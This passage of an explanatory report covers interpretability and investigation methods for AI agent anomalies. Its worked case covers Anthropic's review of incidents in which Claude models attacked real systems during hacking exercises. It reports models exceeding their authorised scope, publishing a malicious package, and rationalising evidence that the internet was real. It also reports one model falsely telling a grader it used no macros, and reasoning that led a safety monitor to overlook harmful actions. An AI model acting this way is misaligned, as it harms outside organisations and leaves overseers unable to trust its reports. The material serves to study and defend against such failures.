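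Models asked to pick out the influential steps from the text did poorly. Du and colleagues then trained models specifically for this task. When the solution was wrong, 55 to 60 per cent of the steps that the stronger trained models ranked in the top 0.5 per cent were influential, compared with at most 16 per cent when it was right. This is encouraging for people who investigate failures, though many of the influential steps in wrong solutions just stated the final answer, and such steps are easy to spot.

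Testing every sentence of a long run is expensive. If the purchasing agent wrote ten sentences at each of its 60 steps, 100 continuations per sentence would cost about $450,000 at the price used earlier for Claude Opus 5.5. Testing only the ten sentences at step 31, and stopping each continuation as soon as the agent makes the comparison or skips it, would cost about $190.

### Questioning the agent afterwards

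Asking the agent follow-up questions takes even less effort. The investigator should ask them in a copy of the finished run, because each question and answer becomes part of the context. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking for explanations can change how well a model performs, and that explanations vary between runs. Twenty answers to the same question are therefore more informative than one. If the agent blames the discount in 11 answers and the catalogue's layout in 9, it has no consistent explanation.

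The investigator can ask another copy of the model the same question in a new conversation, showing it the page and the order but not the agent's reasoning. If the copy also cites the discount, anyone could have guessed that answer from the page, and the agent's explanation adds little. For a stricter test, the investigator can show the copy a false record in which the agent ordered a single pack. If the copy justifies that order just as confidently, its explanations are weak evidence of why the agent acted.

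The wording of a question can also influence the answer. "Why did you order 4,000 filters?" implies that the agent meant to order that many, and "Was it the discount?" suggests a reason. "How many filters did you intend to buy?" avoids both problems, and the investigator can check the reply against the notes. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue that a long conversation gives a deceptive model many chances to contradict itself. But they consider conversation less suitable for high-stakes cases, where a model might mislead its questioner.

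Consistent answers about why an agent acted can still be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B posts about personal disputes, each with a user's opinion added, and asked it to explain its verdicts. It attributed them to the user's opinion about 1 per cent of the time, whether or not the opinion had changed the verdict. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same transcripts, attributed the verdict to the opinion every time, so neither model's answers helped to show when the opinion had made a difference.

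A better check is to remove the words the agent says its decision depended on and see whether a fresh copy decides differently. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used self-consistency checks of this type and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the task.

More recent research disagrees about how much self-explanations help. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease, along with their reasons. Other models then predicted what each one would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

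(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. Actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also raised accuracy more than explanations from other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

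Karvonen and colleagues found neither benefit. Explanations from the two models they tested didn't help predict the effect of an edit. In a separate test, a model trained on data about its own behaviour predicted that behaviour no better than a different model trained on the same data. They suggest that the results may disagree because the tasks were different. Mayne and colleagues studied decisions based on a short list of facts, while Karvonen and colleagues studied mistakes and oddities in open-ended conversations. An order for 4,000 filters is much more like the oddities, so an investigator shouldn't count on Mayne and colleagues' more favourable result.

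Even in the favourable study, 5 to 15 per cent of explanations misled every model that used them. In a traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

### When the agent has to write its reasoning down

The main reply is that reasoning text can be informative when a model can't do the task without it. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before producing each fragment of text. On a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so those results are part of how it reaches the answer.

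Du and colleagues found that reasoning on hard competition problems nearly always contained at least one influential step, while reasoning on easy problems often contained none. OpenAI reports that Astra can evade a monitor on some tasks when told to, but doesn't seem able to hide reasoning that a task requires. A chain of thought can also be useful when it mentions only some of the causes of an agent's behaviour, because it may still reveal a plan to skip a check.

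An agent's written reasoning helps explain some steps more than others. Copying a pack size from a page takes little calculation, so the purchasing agent could misread it and write nothing relevant. Finding the cheapest of five suppliers after delivery charges and discounts probably requires some written sums. The investigator can check this by making the agent choose a supplier without writing any reasoning. If its choices get much worse, it needs the sums, and a wrong figure in them may well have caused a bad choice.

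That protection is shrinking, since OpenAI says Astra can complete a much larger set of tasks without a chain of thought. A task that forced an older model to write out its working may not force a newer one to, so investigators should repeat the check whenever the model changes.

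## Looking inside the model for partial explanations

When the purchasing agent notes a pack size of 1 without writing any reasoning about it, the transcript can't show why, but the model's internal calculations might. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the context. The operator doesn't have to save these numbers, because anyone with the exact context from step 14 and the same version of the model can run the text through it again and reproduce them to within small rounding differences. The hospital could do this with an open-weight model on its own computer, but with a hosted model it would need the developer's help.

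The theorems about complete explanations don't rule out explaining one behaviour on one input. Even that explanation can be untidy, because a model may reach an answer in several ways at once.

### Many overlapping rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models solved arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". The researchers used activation patching to find the relevant parts of each model. They ran the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", saved its activations, and copied them one component at a time into a run on the original problem. A component was relevant if copying its activations made the right answer much less likely.

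In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and late layers were enough to get the sums right. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was strongly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range more likely. The model reached an answer such as 158 by adding up many small effects like this. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to an algorithm or a memorised table. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums that matched the type fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, so the remaining heuristics were often enough to get the right answer.

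Sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than sums it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The mistakes therefore didn't come from missing rules. If the purchasing agent misread the pack size in a similar way, there may be no single faulty rule to find. These results come from short sums in models that are now old, and the researchers chose the types of rule themselves.

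About five months later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku used parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One route estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

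The rule about final digits was also active in text with no written sum. It helped the model predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, and swapping it for the rule for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. An agent that reuses rules this widely might make mistakes on a catalogue page that looks ordinary to a person.

### Probes

The main tools for studying activations need different inputs and produce different kinds of evidence.

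| Tool | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from many labelled examples | A guess at one chosen property, such as the pack size |
| Attribution graph | One prompt and a trained stand-in for part of the model | A diagram of the internal steps that led to one output token |
| Verbal description | One activation and a model trained to describe it | A few short passages of text |

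Zheng and colleagues used a probe to find faulty steps from a model's activations. The investigator could use the same method to check whether the purchasing agent's model had represented the real pack size. They would collect several thousand catalogue pages with known pack sizes, run the model on each page, and save the activation h at the point where the agent is about to write its note. For each possible pack size, a linear probe calculates a score, w · h + b. Training adjusts w and b until the correct size usually gets the highest score. The investigator would then test the probe on new pages before applying it to step 14.

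Nikankin and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and each position in their sums. The probes recovered the answer accurately only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards, which suggested where the model computed it.

If the probe reads 100 at step 14, the model may have had the right pack size available and still written 1. But the probe might only be detecting that "100" appears somewhere on the page. Training it on pages where 100 is also a part number or a price would make this less likely. Even if the probe does detect the pack size, the model may not use that information. To test this, the investigator can alter the activation so that the probe reads a different size, then check whether the agent's note changes.

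A null result from a probe is weak evidence that the information was absent, since a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. A probe trained on ordinary pages may also be unreliable on the unusual page that caused the anomaly. Investigators have to think of a property before they can probe for it, and Lindsey and colleagues expect that coming up with the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it.

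### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a way to look for a mechanism without guessing it first. Lindsey and colleagues built theirs as follows:

1. They trained a stand-in for the parts of the model that process each token separately. It had 30 million features, few of them active at once, and many of these matched a recognisable concept such as "Texas".
2. They ran one prompt and recorded the active features. They added "error nodes" for whatever the stand-in failed to reproduce.
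3. They copied the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and held them fixed. This made the effect of one feature on another a matter of simple multiplication and addition.
4. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, removed the minor contributions and grouped similar features by hand.
5. They suppressed or swapped features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

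One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". In a medical example, features for pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt didn't name the condition. Suppressing them changed which symptom the model suggested asking about.

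The last step is essential because the graph describes the stand-in, which may work differently from the model. Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the strongest evidence, because their method of altering features guarantees some of the internal effects.

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. When a graph worked, they could usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours. But each graph explains one output token, and the purchasing agent writes thousands of tokens in a run. They also warn that their method could easily miss a calculation that matters for safety, so finding nothing suspicious is only slightly reassuring.

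Holding attention fixed leaves out why the model drew on one part of the text and not another, which could be the whole explanation of a misread page. For example, a graph might show that the agent's "1" came from the price line, but not why the model attended to the price instead of the words "100 per pack".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. A model contains many attention heads, each of which moves information between tokens. For each head, the current token and every token it could draw on together produce a score, and higher scores attract more attention. If the current token has features uᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the other token has features vⱼ with strengths bⱼ, the score is

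Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + bias and error terms

where W is a table of numbers belonging to that head. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features, so the researchers could list the pairs that mattered most.

They tried this on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph had shown only that the model copied the letter B from the list of options. The extended method found heads that attended to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. But tokens compete for attention, and the method doesn't automatically show why a particular token received less of it. An investigator would still have to look for whatever drew attention away from "100 per pack".

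### Descriptions in words

A newer method produces text that an investigator can read directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started with two copies of the model they wanted to study. They trained one copy to turn an activation into a short description, and the other to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both improved when the rebuilt activation, ĥ, came closer to the original, h. The researchers measured success as

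1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many examples. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the descriptions to be true. The researchers began the training with summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be processing, and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The descriptions often contain false details. For example, one might mention a specific historical source that isn't in the text, though the text is about the same period. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and statements that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. These checks only cover statements about the text, because nobody can check a description of the model's reasoning by reading the text.

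The descriptions are therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92". References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive.

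In another case, early versions of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the reply began, which made the researchers suspect badly prepared training examples. They found faulty examples where someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

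An internal description can also contradict what an agent writes. Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a programming task without macros, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. According to the internal descriptions, the line was meant to mislead whoever graded the work, but the visible output contained no such reasoning. The descriptions strengthen the evidence of an intent to deceive, since the false statement alone could have been a mistake, but they could also be wrong. Anthropic also used internal evidence when it investigated the Claude Mythos 5 incident.

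This method uses about 500 tokens to describe each activation, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The purchasing run contains about 93,000 tokens, so describing all of them would take about 46 million. Describing only the 50 tokens around the note at step 14 would take about 25,000, but the investigator first needs to find the important step by other means.

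Sampling tokens at random can miss the important ones. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 had recognised it was being evaluated, the researchers described 50 random tokens from each response. In one scenario, this detected less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, because the relevant passage was a small part of a long response. The choice of layer also matters. For a model the researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, descriptions from just before the middle layer revealed the motive, while those from a later layer mentioned only some of the resulting behaviour.

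Unlike a linear probe, this method doesn't require the investigator to choose a property in advance, and it may pick up information that a linear probe can't. But the describing model is a language model, so it can infer things that weren't in the activation, whereas a probe only adds up weighted numbers.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Sometimes an investigator only needs to know whether a behaviour arose in the usual way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed checking this automatically, an approach it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault and an AI system that predicts what the security cameras will show. The system may predict that the cameras will show the diamond because the diamond will stay there, or because a thief will tamper with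 the cameras. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the calculations behind it should differ.

In an interview with the ARC researcher Mark Xu, Filan (2023) explains that the idea is meant to warn of a "treacherous turn", when an AI system that has behaved well starts to act against its overseers.

A crude detector for the purchasing agent could use activations from several thousand orders that people had checked. If μ is their average and Σ records how they vary together, the distance of a new activation h from normal is

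D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The hospital could hold any order with an unusually large D² until a person had looked at it. This might catch an error that nobody had thought to test for, but it would also flag harmless novelties, such as the first catalogue page in Danish.

A more serious weakness is that a normal mechanism can produce an unexpected outcome. Suppose the agent usually treats a low price as a sign of a single item, which is nearly always right. When it applies the same rule to a cheap pack of 100 filters, nothing unusual happens inside the model, so the detector flags nothing. An agent that relies on heuristics is likely to make many of its mistakes this way.

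*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many kinds of detectors on models with planted quirks. The study trained the detectors on normal behaviour, then used them to flag cases that differed substantially from it. Some detectors distinguished normal from anomalous cases well, but only on certain tasks.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its approach on the assumption that surprising behaviour always has an explanation somewhere in the system's structure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that an outrageous coincidence always has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits, which are fixed networks of simple logical operations.

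The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Each takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. The "coincidence" is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is therefore about

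(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding, so roughly a thousand should succeed. The chance that none does is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and some advice about its structure. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept, but for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice makes it accept. "Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the program's running time and the advice's length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. ARC asks for 99 per cent because requiring 100 per cent would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which is unproven and which most computer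 scientists expect to be false.

This is compatible with the limits on short explanations, because the advice can be longer than the circuit. The advice also doesn't have to make sense to a person, because ARC wants explanations that a computer can use to detect anomalies or estimate risks. Even if the conjecture is true, the advice for a particular system could be very hard to find, and an investigator could end up able to detect anomalies reliably but unable to say what caused them.

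The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since put anomaly detection "mostly on the back burner" while it studies why models perform well in the first place. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's overview, describes anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan and reports that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

Much of the current work is about estimating the frequency of a behaviour without relying on samples of it. This would help with failures too rare to find by resampling. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, an ARC researcher reports that methods using a model's internals beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. ARC also has an algorithm that beats sampling at estimating the average output of simple networks, but that result is an average over networks with random weights, and a trained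 purchasing agent is much more complicated.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director calls the bet that all computational phenomena have good explanations "very likely to be true", but gives less than even odds to a second bet, that finding the explanations won't be much harder than finding the phenomena. The director sees about a 10 per cent chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

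### Whether irreducibility limits interpretability

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, argues that studying a model's internals has limited benefits. It suggests that the interactions between an advanced AI agent and its environment will probably be computationally irreducible, as those of ecosystems often seem to be. If so, analysing the agent's internal data can't predict its behaviour more efficiently than running it in that exact environment. Simpler, coarse-grained models could reliably predict only a few things. The essay therefore favours simple safety measures, such as limiting the actions available to an agent.

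The essay's main cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the bottom up. The essay blames its failure on irreducibility, but two readers, Beren and Esben, replied that the project may simply have been badly managed. Beren added that neural networks are far easier to study than brains, because researchers can read every activation exactly, make identical copies and change one thing at a time.

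Another reader, Erik, accepted that nobody can predict an advanced agent's every action without running it, but argued that people rarely need to. Someone who understood how the chess program AlphaZero works could predict that it would win without predicting its moves. Internal details might similarly allow a coarse prediction of whether an AI system is deceptive. Beth objected that the argument proves too much, since people make useful predictions about one another from goals and habits. The essay's author agreed with her, and said the main point was that intentions are hard to read from a brain. The author also conceded that interpretability research is making progress, but considered that progress too slow.

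The replies are right that irreducibility doesn't rule out useful internal evidence. The essay only calls irreducibility plausible, and a system with no general shortcut can still have predictable features. The essay gives little reason to expect practical results like the discovery of the mistranslated training examples. Its pessimism about the speed of progress has held up better, since attribution graphs gave satisfying results on only a quarter of prompts more than two years later.

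Investigating a finished run is also easier than the task the essay considers. The essay quotes ecologists who observe that the behaviour of complex ecosystems "can often be readily deconstructed and explained in hindsight", even when the explanation doesn't help with prediction.

The essay's argument applies more strongly to repairs. Suppose the internal evidence shows that a low price led the model to treat a pack as a single filter, and the hospital retrains the model to correct this. The hospital would still have to run the agent on the next supplier's pages to find out whether the new model reads them correctly, because nobody has tested it on them.

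## A worked case: Anthropic's investigation of the Claude Mythos 5 incident

In 2026 Anthropic used most of the methods described so far to explain a real anomaly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill in which the player has to find a hidden piece of data on a target machine. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access to the real internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, knew about the error.

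| Model | Runs | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its target, then broke into a neighbouring system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
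| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Tried eight times to give up, but also broke into an outside system | It used up its token budget |

The Mythos 5 run worried Anthropic most. Fifteen outside machines, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software, installed the package. One of these machines leaked the credentials that the model then used to enter the database.

### Two searches

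Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents within a day.

To work that fast, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The missing set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. It wasn't among the original 141,006 runs, so reading those more carefully wouldn't have found it.

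Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 per cent) that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses. Claude read those and found the same four incidents, and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is a reasonable check, but four is a small number. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in 16, and the result is statistically compatible with a recall as low as 47 per cent. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like before it designed the second search, and it reports no estimate of what the first stage missed. But a model can hardly attack a system over the internet without an address appearing in its transcript, so the first stage probably missed very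 few such attacks, though it is harder to be confident in Claude's reading of the 9.2 million.

### The claim that Anthropic withdrew

In July Anthropic reported that Claude had "believed" the systems it reached were part of the simulation. The evidence for this was the models' chain of thought, which often referred to the internet as a simulation. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test.

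By 31 August Anthropic was less sure. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) raised the possibility that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation. It left open whether they had worked out that the internet was real and whether they had knowingly ignored the signs. In September Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

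The transcript shows that Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote "simulation". To conclude that it attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, an investigator also has to show that the text expressed the view guiding the model, and that the model would have acted differently with a different view. As of July, Anthropic had not tested either claim.

In its September assessment, Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively to justify what it was doing, and to recklessness, meaning that the model kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both in earlier models.

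### What the reasoning contained

Anthropic's main method was to read the model's chain of thought alongside its actions, numbering each passage by the action that followed it. Before action 81, Mythos 5 wrote that a defence it had met on PyPI "smells like the REAL internet". Before action 82, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated. When security scanners later installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic had also reported the model's hesitation in July, describing it as an early doubt that the model had reasoned itself out of.

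In five places the model responded to signs of a real system by noting that its next step would work whether the system was real or simulated. Anthropic points out that the model wasn't considering a harmful action in any of them, so they provide little evidence about its attitude to harm, though they might suggest that it didn't care whether the system was real.

To find out whether the evidence itself was unclear, Anthropic gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the run, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to be evidence of a real system. In the original reasoning, the model had clearly recognised a result as evidence of the real internet three times, which Anthropic gives as 1 per cent. It treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the remaining 27 per cent. (Three cases make 1 per cent of roughly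 300, so this count can't cover all of the run's nearly 1,900 actions.)

The gap between 79 and 1 per cent overstates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, whereas nobody had asked the original. The original had also been told that there was no internet, which is a legitimate reason to want stronger evidence, but that reason should have carried less weight as results accumulated. If the model started out thinking a simulation was 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each new result was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation, seven independent results would bring the odds to about even. The results weren't fully independent, since a very thorough replica would produce many of them together, but the run contained far more than seven.

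The comparison was fairer for the internal research model, because it had spent a long stretch openly debating whether its surroundings were real. Anthropic found that, in its reasoning, the model had labelled 31 per cent of the evidence from that stretch as real, while a separate copy labelled 66 per cent as real. When Anthropic replayed the debate, the model again concluded in 75 per cent of replays that it was in a simulation, so the original conclusion was not due to chance.

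Reasoning like this can also mislead an automated reader. Anthropic ran one of its Claude-based monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when the chain of thought was included and about 50 per cent when it was removed. Because of the model's explanations, the monitor had treated the actions as if nothing real was at stake. An investigator who uses a language model to search transcripts could therefore search them both with and without the reasoning.

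### Questions to a paused run

Anthropic also cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 had settled on uploading the package, it said yes in up to 88 per cent of answers when asked whether its actions might affect real systems. The rate was about 15 per cent by action 250 and near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

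Twice during the run, the software replaced the model's long context with a summary. After the first summary the rate fell to almost nothing, and after the second it jumped to about 40 per cent. Nothing about the internet had changed at either moment, so the shifts probably came from what the summaries kept and left out.

The answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. The model acknowledged possible harm 13 per cent of the time when asked normally and 27 per cent when told that its answer was a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming certainty in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent.

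Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of a belief. That conclusion is too strong if the model changed its estimate in response to the question, since each answer might have matched its estimate at the time. Either way, an investigator can't treat just one of the answers as the model's view.

When asked whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, Opus 4.7 said yes 75 per cent of the time. Anthropic then asked who exactly had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company, and the model conceded every time that it had no permission. The second question makes the right answer fairly obvious, so these answers show that the model could recognise the problem when someone pointed it out, but not that it had recognised it during the attack.

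### Editing the record and resampling

The most informative experiments changed the record and let the model continue. Anthropic chose two points in the Mythos 5 run: action 58, when the model was still exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. It added signs that the surrounding systems were real, or signs that they were simulated, and sampled the next five turns. Another Claude model invented the tool results, so nothing reached the outside world. These are the results at action 67:

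| Change to the record | Model wrote that the target might be real | Model acted outside its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 11% | About 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | About 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | About 45% |

The added signs changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on its actions. At action 58 the rate of actions outside the sandbox was higher, at 74 to 89 per cent, but again didn't clearly depend on the evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the July account, in which the model attacked because it hadn't realised that the systems were real. If that had been the whole explanation, making the systems look real should have reduced the attacks.

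The model did respond when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. It then never went ahead with the upload by its original route, although in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do it. The model's view of its situation therefore did affect its behaviour, but it stopped only when the evidence ruled out any other interpretation.

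Anthropic suspected that the model was carrying on partly because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a reminder at different distances from a harmful action, saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

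Three turns of the model's own activity undid more than half of the reminder's effect. Anthropic calls this momentum and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in this method. Every continuation started partway through a recorded run, so where the model had already done something harmful, it may have misbehaved partly because it was continuing what it had begun. The experiments can show what kept this run going, but not how likely Mythos 5 would be to go down the same path in a fresh run.

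Resampling also undermined the most hopeful finding of the July report. Anthropic had noted that its most recent model stopped on its own when it realised its target was real. It found this consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but called for more tests. When Anthropic restarted that run from the moment the model recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original result had been lucky. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would still have stopped within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. If the model tended to repeat its earlier decisions, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

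Anthropic then wrote the first words of the model's reasoning for it. The model backed off every time when this opening was a statement that the systems were real, and never when it was a statement that they were simulated. With a neutral opening, it backed off 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent without inserted text, so inserting any text may have had some effect. The fair baseline for the other two openings is therefore 14 per cent. When Anthropic offered the model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it within four turns of losing its target in every continuation.

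A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, which engaged with the real site in 69 per cent of continuations without the record and 67 per cent with it. This makes sense because the model had already recognised that the site was real. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut engagement to 23 per cent, nearly all of which was reading without changing anything, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7's attack depended on its assumption that access was permitted. Two models had attacked real systems in similar exercises for different reasons, so evidence that would have stopped one had almost no effect on the other.

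### A second incident with the same model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a false statement about the internet can't explain this incident.

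*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the worst of those runs, in which the model tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. The researchers took the automatic summary of the model's earlier work and added facts showing that this person was real and unconnected to the test. With about four such facts, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 facts added. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples, which is compatible with a true rate between 4 and 30 per cent.

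This supports Anthropic's finding that the model's behaviour doesn't always match its stated judgement, though the support isn't fully independent because the two teams worked closely together and shared their results. The gap also depended on how the question was worded. Järviniemi and colleagues saw clear evidence of it in six of the models they tested when they asked about harm, but in three when they asked only whether the person was real.

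### Weak evidence from activations

Anthropic used two tools to examine Mythos 5's activations. One turns them into short verbal descriptions. The other, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word, such as "perhaps".

Where the model wrote that its environment was simulated, the lens picked up words of uncertainty at 11.6 per cent of positions, against 8.2 per cent in comparable text. Anthropic also examined 234 actions for which the reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation. In 44 of them (19 per cent), the verbal descriptions indicated that something was real, although the model had written nothing like that nearby. Both results are consistent with the model having doubts it didn't write down. But the first difference is small, and the second result has no comparison group, which it needs because such descriptions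 often contain false details.

The descriptions also suggested rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless. One included the phrase "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the description may have referred to that argument rather than to rationalisation. Anthropic considers the activation results inconclusive on their own.

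Of its methods, Anthropic would trust the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Yet the July mistake came from reading the chain of thought, and both methods depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately. The edited resampling deserves more weight on the narrower question of what would have stopped the run, because it measures actions. But it relies on language models, which graded nearly all the outputs. Anthropic couldn't check every grade by hand and has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

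### Replicating the behaviour in simulations

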